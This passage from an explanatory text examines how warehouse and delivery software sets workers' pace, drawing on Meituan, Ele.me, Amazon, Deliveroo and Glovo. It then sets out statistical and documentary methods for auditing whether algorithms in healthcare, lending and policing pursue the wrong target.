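Software in warehouses and on delivery rounds can set the pace of somebody's work minute by minute, whereas a bank's algorithm affects a customer a few times a year, when it decides on a loan or a credit limit. Operators set the pace this way because they need to save time to meet the delivery times they have promised customers.

### From a delivery promise to a worker's pace

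Planning software works backwards from the promise. If a parcel must arrive tomorrow, it has to be on a particular lorry tonight, and someone has to take it off the shelf before then. The required pace in the warehouse is

$$\text{pick rate} = \frac{\text{items due out}}{\text{pickers} \times \text{working hours}}.$$

Suppose 54,000 items must leave during a shift, and 20 pickers each work nine hours. Each has to pick 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. If two call in sick, the others have to pick 333 an hour. The delivery promise fixes the number of items and the deadline, and the budget fixes the number of staff, so only the pace can change.

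Route optimisers can put the same pressure on drivers. The cheapest plan that delivers every parcel on time may allow two minutes per stop and no time to find a toilet. The driver then has to make up the time by running or parking badly.

Many operators also score workers by comparing their pace with the planned one, and use the scores to decide who gets a warning or the best shifts. The score records how quickly someone finished a task but usually not how they did it. A picker who lifts a heavy box alone gets a better score than one who waits for a colleague to help.

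### How a time limit tightens itself

An operator that sets its limits from past performance can speed up the work without anyone deciding to. In an invented example, a platform gives riders 40 minutes to deliver a meal to a customer 5 km away. Late riders lose pay, so they hurry just enough to be on time, and deliveries are spread evenly between 75% and 100% of the limit. Each month the platform takes the fastest 80% of deliveries and makes the slowest of these the new limit:

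$$L_{n+1} = 0.75L_n + 0.8 \times 0.25L_n = 0.95L_n.$$

The table shows how fast a rider must travel if waiting for the kitchen and climbing the customer's stairs take 20 minutes.

| Month | Time limit (minutes) | Time left for riding (minutes) | Average speed needed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 38.0 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 36.1 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 34.3 | 14.3 | 21.0 |
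| 5 | 32.6 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| 6 | 31.0 | 11.0 | 27.4 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 9.4 | 31.9 |

The time limit falls by about a quarter, but the speed the rider needs on the road more than doubles, because waiting for the kitchen and climbing the stairs take as long as before. Every delivery is still on time, so the platform's figures show only improvement. Some of the fastest deliveries were fast because the kitchen was quick, the road was empty or the rider ran a red light, but the system treats them all as evidence of what a normal rider can do.

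The time limit stops falling when riders can't or won't go any faster and more deliveries arrive late. The platform could stop it sooner by setting a minimum based on a safe speed. At a safe average of 20 km/h, the ride takes 15 minutes and the whole delivery 35, so the limit would stop falling in month 4.

### Meituan and Ele.me

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", an investigation of Meituan and Ele.me, the country's two largest food delivery platforms. It reported that the maximum time for a 3 km delivery had fallen from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders described speeding, running red lights and riding against traffic to avoid penalties for lateness. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the magazine that riders who hurried were giving the system data that led it to predict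 shorter times.

A platform can also save time by having more riders and matching orders better, so shorter limits don't prove that riders were going faster. *Renwu* cited Shanghai police figures showing that, on average, a delivery rider was killed or injured every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. These figures show that the work was dangerous, but showing that tighter limits made it more dangerous would require the rate of deaths and injuries per delivery over several years.

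The case is mainly a conflict of interests. Platforms and customers gained from faster meal deliveries, while riders and the people they might hit bore the risk. Some riders also said the app's navigation had directed them against traffic, which may simply have been an error.

Within a day, Ele.me responded by announcing a button to let customers give their rider another five or ten minutes. Critics objected that this made customers responsible for a problem the platform had created. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility and more time in bad weather. In July 2021, seven government bodies told platforms to relax delivery times and not to hold riders to the strictest results of their algorithms.

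That September Meituan explained how it set its time limits. It calculated one estimate from a model of past deliveries and three protective estimates from factors such as distance and local conditions, then used the longest of the four. This sets a minimum, as in the invented example, but it protects riders only if the three protective estimates don't also come from rushed deliveries.

Meituan later introduced compulsory breaks after long hours, and in late 2024 it said it would phase out pay deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025. The evidence that the rules changed is stronger than the evidence that riders' conditions improved, because the platforms supply most of the information about results. Longer delivery time limits may also do little for riders paid by the delivery, who have to hurry to earn the same amount if the rate per order falls. Independent data on injuries per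 million deliveries and earnings per hour would better show whether conditions have improved.

### Amazon's warehouse targets

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (December 2024) presents the results of an 18-month investigation of Amazon by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, which Bernie Sanders chaired. It draws on 135 interviews with workers and on internal company documents. Amazon objected that the interviewees were a tiny, unverified fraction of its workforce. That objection is reasonable, and the internal documents are stronger evidence.

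Workers told the committee that they had to pick as many as 450 items an hour, or seal as many as 600 small packages. At some workstations, a timer counts the seconds since the last scan. Amazon also tracks inactive time. One worker who had accumulated 48 minutes of inactive time explained that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes and issued a written warning for the rest.

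Amazon says its expectations are reasonable because it bases them on what the team at each site is achieving that week. But a standard based on current performance rises when people speed up, as in the delivery example. According to the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon compares people doing the same job at the same site and may discipline the slowest 5%. Somebody is always in that group, however fast everyone works. In 2020 Amazon flagged these workers only if they also worked at or below half the expected rate, which would have protected most of them, but the committee could not establish whether this condition still applied. Amazon says it rarely dismisses anyone for slowness.

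### The internal studies on pace and injury

Injuries at Amazon fell unexpectedly in early 2020, to 40% below their 2019 level. The company had paused discipline for slow work and temporarily allowed unlimited unpaid time off because of the pandemic. It set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why injuries had dropped. The team analysed 42 variables for about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

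Soteria found that faster work was associated with more injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning about speed. Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. The team asked to keep the pause in discipline and to test more generous time off, but senior managers refused. The managers wanted proposals that would reduce injuries without "negatively impacting rate/productivity".

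The warnings may not have caused the injuries reported after them. Someone whose back already hurts may slow down, get a warning and only then report the injury. The pandemic also changed many things in the warehouses at once, and a statistical model may not separate all their effects.

In 2022 Amazon's Soteria team proposed leaving a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brought a worker the next container of goods. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check Soteria's analysis. Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between pace and injury. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers were more prone to injury, which it called "frailty".

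Core AI's comparison does not show that making people work faster is safe. Suppose an experienced picker has one injury per 1,000 shifts at 250 items an hour and two at 350, while a newcomer has two at 100 items an hour and three at 200. If each works at their lower speed, the experienced picker is faster and has fewer injuries, although speeding up would put both at greater risk. Core AI acknowledges that it had no data on the rates workers were told to meet, and that some people may have been slow because they were already hurt.

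A trial of the longer gap at some sites and not others could have shown which team was right. Core AI recommended against the trial and Amazon cancelled it.

Another team, Project Elderwand, studied the lower backs of pickers in warehouses with robots. It recommended at most 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, compared with an average of 2,398. It estimated that this limit would cut the risk of *musculoskeletal disorders*, injuries to muscles, nerves and tendons, by 19.1%. Picks would fall by the same percentage, so the team may have assumed that risk is proportional to picks. But it also estimated that every extra 100 picks raise the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies a reduction of only 3% to 4%.

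The difference matters because Amazon would need about 24% more picking shifts to handle the same number of items. Each picker would be safer, but if the risk per shift falls by only 3% or 4%, total injuries among pickers could rise. The limit would clearly reduce total injuries only if risk increases steeply above it.

Amazon says a pilot of Elderwand's forced breaks was ineffective. According to testimony its lawyers cited to the committee, technical problems kept the software from enforcing the limit. That is a reason to change the software, but it doesn't show whether the limit would have prevented back injuries.

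In a 2021 trial of job rotation at a warehouse in Washington state, pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on another task had 50% fewer musculoskeletal disorders. Their average rate fell from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above its original level by the end of the trial. The trial covered one site for about three months, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that the slowdown from safer work can be temporary. Amazon has said that it uses some form of job rotation, but the Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that it had adopted this programme.

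Amazon says safety is its top priority. If so, setting a pace that injures people was at first a case of choosing the wrong target. It became a conflict of interest once managers had seen evidence of harm and rejected changes because of their effect on productivity. The evidence was disputed by 2022, but nothing in the documents suggests that managers doubted it when they made those decisions in 2020.

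### Are Amazon's warehouses getting safer?

American employers must record work injuries that need more than first aid. The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses had 6.54 such injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023, compared with an industry average of 4.8. In each of the seven years up to 2023, Amazon's rate was nearly double that of all other warehouses combined.

Amazon compares itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, where the average rate was 5.4. It argues that this is fair because its own warehouses average 1,400 employees. But Amazon runs 168 of the country's 255 warehouses of that size, so its own warehouses make up most of the comparison group. In its courier operations, which it reports separately, the rate was 6.3, compared with an industry average of 9.7.

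Amazon also argues that if the committee were right, injuries would have risen as delivery got faster, but they fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023. It attributes faster delivery to storing goods closer to customers and removing steps from the process. This is a good argument against the idea that fast delivery always requires fast workers, but it doesn't show whether a given worker is more likely to be hurt picking 350 items an hour than 250.

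The size of the improvement depends on the starting year. The rate was unusually high in 2019, at 9.01 injuries per 100 workers, and the fall since 2017 was only about 10%. Amazon later reported that its US warehouse rate had fallen 39% in the six years to 2025, including 16% in the last year. Applying the 39% fall to the committee's 2019 figure gives a rate of about 5.5, so on these figures the rate has improved even from 2017, a fairer starting point, by roughly a quarter.

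Amazon promised in 2021 to halve its injury rate by 2025, but it has fallen short, according to *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions. The coalition found that Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 was nearly twice that of other warehouses, and that 38% of its US workers worked at sites where the overall injury rate rose that year.

Independent research suggests that automation has reduced severe injuries in warehouses but increased less serious ones. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses, using records from 2016 to 2019. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). Robots can save people from walking and heavy lifting, but staff repeat the same small movements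 more often. The researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the rise in non-severe injuries. Their data are old, and the sites may have differed in other ways.

### What regulators and courts have decided

The main legal test of whether Amazon's pace is dangerous ended in the company's favour. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022) reported that 10 of the 12 processes inspectors examined created a serious hazard. The department cited Amazon at three warehouses, but in July 2024 a judge dismissed four of the citations after weeks of testimony, some of it about Soteria. He found no substantial link between high injury rates and specific jobs, according to the trade association Washington Retail's *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024). The state's appeals board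 upheld the decision that October, as The Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reported.

The judge ruled on whether the department had proved its case about those warehouses. His ruling gives reason to doubt that the evidence on pace is conclusive, but it does not explain why Amazon's injury rate was so much higher than the rate at other warehouses.

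France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million for excessive monitoring, including tracking how long scanners were inactive and how quickly staff scanned items, according to Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024). In December 2025 the country's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million and found some of the real-time productivity tools lawful, PPC Land reports.

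In November 2026 New York's labour department began investigating JFK8, an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 workers. Workers there complain that the company has not given them written quotas, which state law requires. One worker said that supervisors asked for 150 units an hour while managers called 250 the "new normal" in messages, according to Irizarry Aponte in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*. Amazon says that it complies with the law and does not use fixed quotas. The department has not announced any findings.

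Another dispute may have started with a simple software error. Lashone Brown, who worked at an Amazon warehouse, alleges that the company's automated attendance system treated his approved medical leave as an unexcused absence and dismissed him five days after the leave began. Black Enterprise's *Amazon Warehouse Worker Fired While Recovering From On-The-Job Injuries, Lawsuit Says* reports his claim that Amazon's staff acknowledged the mistake but did not correct it. His lawyers say the company used the mistake to punish him for seeking compensation. If they are right, the software made the mistake, but Amazon left it uncorrected because of a conflict of interest.

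### What customers and workers gain

Amazon delivered seven billion items the same or next day in 2023. The economists Jean-François Houde, Peter Newberry and Katja Seim found that expanding its warehouse network had significantly reduced its shipping costs. How much of the saving reaches customers as lower prices depends on competition. Fast delivery is more valuable to people who can't easily get to a shop.

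Better planning can save money without making anyone work harder. The parcel company UPS estimates that its route optimiser, ORION, saves about 100 million miles of driving a year. Drivers gain time only if the company does not fill the saved time with more stops.

An optimiser's target can also include reducing physical strain on workers. Amazon says that its software now directs staff to store and pick goods between shoulder and mid-thigh height where possible, and that this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. These reductions are modest, but the company achieved them without capping picks, which would have slowed the work.

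Delivery platforms also benefit workers by letting them choose when to work. In a 2019 study of American Uber drivers, Keith Chen and colleagues estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from the work as they would have under less flexible arrangements. Food couriers may value flexibility differently, and the benefit depends on whether they can refuse an hour's work without losing access to later hours.

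### Deliveroo's ranking and Glovo's score

Deliveroo's Italian riders booked their hours in advance. The best-ranked could start choosing at 11 a.m. on Monday, the next group at 3 p.m. and everyone else at 5 p.m., when the busiest hours were often already taken. The ranking depended on how often riders worked at peak times and on their *reliability*, which fell if they missed a booked session or cancelled it less than 24 hours ahead.

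The system did not take the reason for an absence into account, so a rider who fell ill or joined a strike on the day lost reliability just like one who didn't feel like working. On 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that this was indirect discrimination, in a case brought by three unions. Deliveroo did make exceptions for riders injured at work and for faults in the app, so the court concluded that it could consider reasons when it chose to. The court ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000. Deliveroo had already stopped using the ranking, and said that the case had not identified a single rider who had suffered discrimination.

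The ranking seems to target the wrong thing when it counts illness against riders, because one day of fever is weak evidence of how reliable a rider will be next week. The company also has a conflict of interest over strikes. A strike works by leaving it short of riders, so it benefits if riders lose their best hours by joining one.

Italy's data protection authority examined a similar system at Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish platform Glovo. Foodinho gave each rider an "excellence score" that affected who could book hours first. In 2021 the authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It found that the company had not properly explained the system to its roughly 19,000 riders, checked that the results were accurate and fair, or given riders a way to have a person review an automated decision.

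The authority opened a second investigation after a rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022 and the platform, apparently in error, sent an automatic message deactivating his account. The investigation also found that the app shared riders' locations with other companies, even when the riders were not working. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million, partly because riders still had no proper way to challenge automated decisions more than three years after the first ruling.

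## How can anyone tell that a system is pursuing the wrong thing?

The researchers who examined the American hospital score had access to the label it was trained to predict, its predictions and the patients' later health records. A patient, borrower or delivery rider usually sees only the decision about their own case, and can't tell from that whether the system made an ordinary mistake or did what its developers built it to do. To tell the difference, someone usually has to compare many decisions with an outcome that the system was not trained to predict.

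### The steps of an audit

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, describe an audit procedure based on their work with hospitals, insurers and government agencies. The auditor starts by writing down which variable the system actually predicts and what it should predict, given the decision it informs. The first can be hard to find. In their example, based on the hospital score, the head of the team using the score says only that it predicts "risk", so the auditor has to find the actual variable in the developer's promotional material. The score is used to decide who gets extra help, so it should predict health needs that extra help could reduce.

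Similar mismatches are common. A clinic that predicts missed appointments may want to know who will choose not to come, but its records of missed appointments also include patients who could not get there. A model that predicts new cases of heart failure is often trained on billing codes, so it has the same weakness as the first sepsis model.

Next, the auditor chooses an outcome that the system was not trained on and that is closer to the system's purpose. In an emergency department, a quick first assessment uses few resources, and missing a critical condition can be fatal. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore asked doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then counted how often the existing triage rules caught them. The rules did much better for White patients than for Black patients.

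The auditor then uses a *same-score comparison* to compare people whom the system treats alike. The auditor sorts people into bands by score and calculates each group's average for the chosen outcome within each band. If the system measures need equally well for everyone, people with the same score should have the same average need, whichever group they belong to.

Finally, the auditor repeats the comparison with records that the operator does not control, such as a death register or another hospital's test results. This check matters most when the operator would benefit from a reassuring result.

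### Equal scores and unequal illness

In a hypothetical example, an insurer scores its members using a model trained to predict their medical costs for the next year. It offers a nurse's help to members with high scores. An auditor divides the members into town residents and people who live in the countryside, far from a clinic. Nurses then test a random sample from each group for uncontrolled diabetes, including people who have not seen a doctor.

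| Score band | Members | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Uncontrolled diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Town | \$2,000 | \$2,000 | 4% |
| Low | Country | \$2,000 | \$2,000 | 9% |
| Middle | Town | \$6,000 | \$6,100 | 18% |
| Middle | Country | \$6,000 | \$5,900 | 31% |
| High | Town | \$15,000 | \$15,000 | 45% |
| High | Country | \$15,000 | \$15,000 | 63% |

A standard accuracy report compares predicted cost with actual cost. Here the predictions are within 2% in every band for both groups, so the report looks excellent. But the last column shows that country members are much more likely to be ill than town members with the same score. If the nurses tested 200 people from each group in the high band, the 18-point difference would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

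The two results are compatible because the average cost in a band depends on both the share of sick members and the cost of treating them:

$$\text{average cost} = s\,c_{\text{sick}} + (1-s)\,c_{\text{well}}.$$

If members without diabetes cost \$6,000 in both groups, those with diabetes in the high band cost \$26,000 in towns and about \$20,300 in the countryside, where it is harder to see a specialist. The average cost is the same in both groups because a larger share of rural members have diabetes, but each receives less treatment.

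Suppose instead that country members in the high band went on to cost \$19,000. The score would then have predicted its own target inaccurately, and better data on country members might fix the error. Obermeyer and colleagues give the real example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood from light passing through the skin. The devices measure the right quantity but are less accurate for Black patients.

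An auditor therefore needs both comparisons. If costs match across groups but illness doesn't, the target is wrong. If neither matches, the system may have both a wrong target and inaccurate predictions. To check, the auditor can correct the cost predictions for each group and compare illness again. Any gap that remains comes from the target. In the experience of Obermeyer and colleagues, wrong targets cause bias far more often than inaccurate predictions of the right target, though the organisations they worked with were not a random sample.

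The groups can also be things other than people, such as routes. A delivery company could take routes that its optimiser rates as equally long and compare driver injuries on those with many stairs and those with few.

### When the check is also a proxy

The outcome used for an audit is usually a proxy too, and Mhasawade and colleagues worked out what such an audit can prove. For example, an audit might use a blood test result, which is a consequence of illness, as a proxy for illness itself. If equally ill people get the same range of results in both groups, then a gap in results between patients with the same score in each group proves a gap in illness. Finding no gap proves less, because a noisy test can hide a real difference.

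The reverse is true for a proxy that comes before the outcome, as high blood pressure comes before a stroke. If people with the same blood pressure have the same stroke risk whichever group they are in, then two groups with equal blood pressure at each score also have equal stroke risk at each score. But a gap in blood pressure does not prove a gap in strokes without further assumptions.

A check with the same bias as the score can miss a bad system. Suppose the auditor had counted recorded diagnoses instead of testing people. Rural members see doctors less often, so some of their illness would be missing from both the score and the check. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that even blood pressure is recorded only for patients who come in for care, and they recommend checking several different measures.

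### Testing for what a model should not predict

A score can also track something it was never meant to measure. Psychologists say a test has *discriminant validity* if it does not capture such things. For example, a tool for diagnosing depression should do more than identify people with chronic pain, because the two conditions may need different treatment. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test for algorithms.

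The auditor needs each person's score and recorded outcomes, but not the model's code. The outcomes must include at least one permissible target, such as exam results, and at least one impermissible target, such as race. The auditor converts the scores into probabilities separately for each outcome, using a set of people kept aside for this purpose. The auditor then calculates a loss for each person and outcome, with a smaller loss meaning a better prediction. One such loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the person's recorded outcome.

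With one permissible outcome, the quantity of interest for person $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = L_i^{\text{impermissible}} - L_i^{\text{permissible}}.$$

The model passes if these differences are above zero by more than chance would explain. When there are several permissible outcomes, the auditor ranks all the losses for each person and checks whether the impermissible outcome tends to be among the worst predicted. The test starts by assuming that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as a permissible one, and the auditor limits the chance of wrongly passing such a model to, say, 5%.

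Coston applied this test to records of American law students. A model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%, so the model passed for gender. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second model, trained to remove information about race, also failed.

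A pass is evidence that the model does not mainly track the impermissible outcome. A failure is inconclusive, as Coston stresses, because the sample may have been too small. Coston converts scores into probabilities so that differences in how common the outcomes are do not distort the comparison, but this does not fully work. In these data, 93% of students were White. A useless score would give every student a 93% chance of being White, with a loss of only 0.07 for each White student. It would also give every student about a 50% chance of above-median grades, with a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore appear better predicted than grades for 93% of students, even though the score contained no information about race.

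The AUROC is better evidence here because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, so the score probably tracked race.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, on data from Broward County, Florida. The test did not show that COMPAS predicted re-arrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25 or Black, though the result for race was borderline. Arrests also depend on where police patrol, so re-arrest would not have been a good target even if COMPAS had passed.

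The same approach could work for the hospital score. An auditor could test whether the score predicts which patients are in the sickest tenth better than it predicts which are in the most expensive tenth. Making both groups the same size would avoid the problem with race in the law school data.

### Why average default rates mislead

The economist Gary Becker proposed an audit for lending called the *outcome test*. If a bank accepts only exceptionally reliable borrowers from one group, those borrowers should default less often than others. A lower default rate in one group therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the bank held that group to a stricter standard.

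An invented case shows the problem. Two groups of 600 people apply for loans, and the bank knows everyone's chance of default exactly.

| Chance of default | 2% | 6% | 9% | 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in group A | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants in group B | 50 | 150 | 200 | 200 |

The next table shows what happens if the bank accepts everyone with a risk below 10%, and what changes if it secretly lowers the limit to 8% for group B.

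| Group and cut-off | Approved | Average default rate | Highest risk approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10% | 500 | 4.2% | 9% |
| B, 10% | 400 | 7.0% | 9% |
| B, 8% | 200 | 5.0% | 6% |

When the bank uses the same cut-off for both groups, group A's borrowers default less often, so the outcome test wrongly suggests that the bank is stricter with group A. With the lower cut-off for group B, the bank turns away 200 people in that group whom it would have accepted had they been in group A. Group B's borrowers still default more often than group A's, so the test again wrongly suggests that the bank is stricter with group A.

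This is called *infra-marginality*. The average includes many borrowers far from the cut-off, whom the bank would have accepted under either rule. The last column gives a better comparison because it shows the people the bank only just accepted. For American mortgages, Blattner and Nelson estimated default rates near the cut-off of 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. This small difference gives no evidence that lenders were applying a stricter standard to minority applicants.

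Few auditors can identify borrowers near the cut-off. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a method that jointly estimates the cut-offs and the spread of risk in each group. They applied it to data from 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the method's results depend on the shape it assumes for the spread of risk.

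An alternative test infers that a lender held a group to a stricter standard only if that group has both a lower approval rate and a better repayment rate. This inference is provably correct if, among applicants with the same chance of repayment, one group's share steadily rises or steadily falls as that chance increases. Real data on lending, education and criminal justice roughly fit this condition. If risk varies much more in one group than in the other, the test can wrongly indicate that a fair lender discriminated.

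The combined test can also miss real discrimination. At the secret 8% cut-off, the bank approves 33% of group B and 83% of group A, but group B's borrowers still default more often. These two signs conflict, so the test is inconclusive.

### Comparing profits instead

Many lenders charge riskier borrowers more instead of refusing them. If a lender prices risk accurately, it should earn similar returns on loans to each group, even when default rates differ. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 79,251 personal loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019. The annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. For their actual risk, Black borrowers and men had paid too little, and women had paid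 too much.

Other explanations fitted less well. The platform aimed for higher returns from Black borrowers and men, which is hard to explain as a cautious lender accepting lower returns from safer customers. The same gaps appeared when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, which makes it less likely that the gaps arose because those groups were better at shopping around.

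The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. They then compared borrowers with the same interest rate instead of the same score. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. An outside auditor could repeat this comparison without access to a lender's model, because interest rates and defaults are usually available.

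This looks like plain error, since the platform was trying to price risk and misjudged it for some groups. The mispricing runs in a different direction from that in a 2019 mortgage study by Robert Bartlett, who also co-wrote this audit, and colleagues. That study found that online lenders overcharged Black and Latino borrowers. The two studies looked at different loans and used different methods, so neither shows what lenders do in general.

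A profit comparison covers only people who got a loan, so it would miss a bank that turned away reliable applicants at random. Coots and colleagues also had to infer race and gender from names and other data. Unequal profits can reveal a conflict of interest, for example if a lender charges more to people with fewer alternatives. But profit counts only what the lender gains, so equal profits do not mean that the loans were good for borrowers.

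### Replays and silent trials

An operator that logs its decisions can *replay* them under another objective. The simplest way is to score the same people with a new target and compare the two lists, as researchers did when they changed the hospital score's label. This works if the outcome of interest doesn't depend on the decision.

It is harder to learn what a decision achieved, because each person in the log was either called or not called. Suppose an insurer chose 200 of 1,000 similar members at random for a call, and 60 of them then brought their blood sugar under control, compared with 160 of the other 800. Calling everyone would have helped about 30%, and calling nobody about 20%, so a call adds 10 percentage points. If the chance of a call varies between members, each person's result has to count in proportion to

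$$\frac{1}{\text{probability of the decision that person received}}.$$

This *off-policy evaluation* fails if the system always calls the highest scorers, because the log then contains no similar people who were not called. *AI as an intervention* recommends that hospitals use it to choose between models before an expensive trial. Replaying decisions requires full access to the log and cannot recover anything that nobody recorded, such as how long pedestrians waited.

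In a *silent trial*, a new system makes predictions about real cases but staff don't see them, so errors can be caught before they affect anyone. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants this way. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the affected side and the image format all differed from the development data. After the team corrected for this, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

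A silent trial catches a wrong target only if someone measures the right outcome. The hospital score predicted costs well, so it would have passed a trial that compared its predictions with costs. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 studies from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the AUROC, and far fewer checked the outputs against the patients' actual clinical condition. No formal guidelines exist for these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

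Silent trials also cannot show how staff will react. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that they can test whether a system diagnoses incoming cases correctly, but cannot directly show that it reduces workload. After launch, the evidence becomes harder to interpret because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If a nurse prevents an illness that the model predicted, the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the data. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* therefore recommends randomised comparisons where possible.

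Such trials are rare. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

### Evidence from outside the organisation

Outsiders seldom have the scores or the logs, so they have to work with less complete evidence.

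People can complain or appeal with access only to their own case, and their complaints and appeals can be the first sign of trouble. But the Greenlining Institute's *Algorithmic Bias Explained* (2021) points out that people may not know that an algorithm was behind a decision. A patient whom a hospital never considered for extra help has no refusal to appeal. The nursing home denials also showed that the success rate of appeals is little guide to the cases that nobody appealed.

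Official incident databases collect reports from many operators, so they can reveal patterns that no single hospital or city would notice. The FDA's MAUDE database holds reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, and NHTSA collects crash reports from companies that run automated cars. Anyone can search the published records. But the reports often come from companies with an interest in how others read them, and calculating an incident rate also requires knowing how often people used the system. Because these databases record events, they have no entry for a sick patient who never got a call. Software that only ranks patients for a nursing programme may not count as a medical device.

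Public cameras and sensors can provide evidence that the operator did not write. Examples include the footage from Austin's school buses and Sydney's traffic-signal records, though researchers need the road agency to release the signal records. A camera covers only the places where it is installed, and it shows what a car did but not why.

Freedom of information laws let people request documents from public bodies, but getting them can take a lot of effort. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, had to sue for records of Medicare's approval pilot. These laws generally don't cover private banks or warehouses, and agencies can often withhold a supplier's trade secrets. In Europe, people can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. One person's data rarely shows what the system is optimising for, but many people could combine theirs.

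Court discovery can force a private company to hand over internal documents, including those that show what its managers wanted and how they rewarded staff. Such documents are some of the best evidence for telling a wrong target from a conflict of interest. But a case has to survive long enough to reach discovery, which took more than two years in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, and many cases settle before then. Courts may also exclude the source code from discovery, as happened in that lawsuit, or keep the documents confidential.

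Whistleblowers can reveal a target or a rejected safety proposal that outsiders would not know to ask about. They may have seen only part of the system, or have a grievance against the company, so their accounts need supporting documents. Anyone who comes forward also risks losing their job.

### Which method reveals what

The table shows what each method can reveal under good conditions.

| Method | Plain error | Wrong target | Conflict of interest |
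|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy report on the system's own target | Yes | No | No |
| Same-score comparison with an independent outcome | Only alongside an accuracy report | Yes, alongside an accuracy report | Shows who loses, but not why |
| Discriminant validity test | No | A warning sign | No |
| Outcome or profit test in lending | Yes, if it finds mispriced risk | No | Sometimes, through unequal profits |
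| Replay of logged decisions | Yes, with corrected inputs | Yes, with a different objective | Shows what the operator would give up |
| Silent trial | Yes | Only if staff measure the intended outcome | No |
| Complaints and appeals | Individual cases | A first sign | A first sign |
| Incident database | A pattern of failures | A first sign | Rarely |
| Public cameras and sensors | Shows the harm, but not the cause | Shows the harm, but not the cause | Shows who bears the harm |
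| Information request | If it yields test results | If it yields the specification | If it yields contracts or payment rules |
| Court discovery | If it yields test results | If it yields the specification | Yes, through internal documents |
| Whistleblower | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, with supporting documents |

An accuracy report and a same-score comparison can together distinguish a wrong target from ordinary error. A silent trial can also do this if staff record both the outcome the system predicts and the one the operator wants. A replay can do it if the auditor first corrects the inputs and then, separately, changes the objective. Documents can also make this distinction possible if they include the target and how well the system met it. The other methods in the table can show that something is wrong, or how much harm it does, but not whether the cause is a wrong target or ordinary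 error.

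## Why does the divergence go unnoticed, and what does that cost?

Nobody orders an audit until they suspect a problem, and a system that meets its target gives its operator little reason for suspicion.

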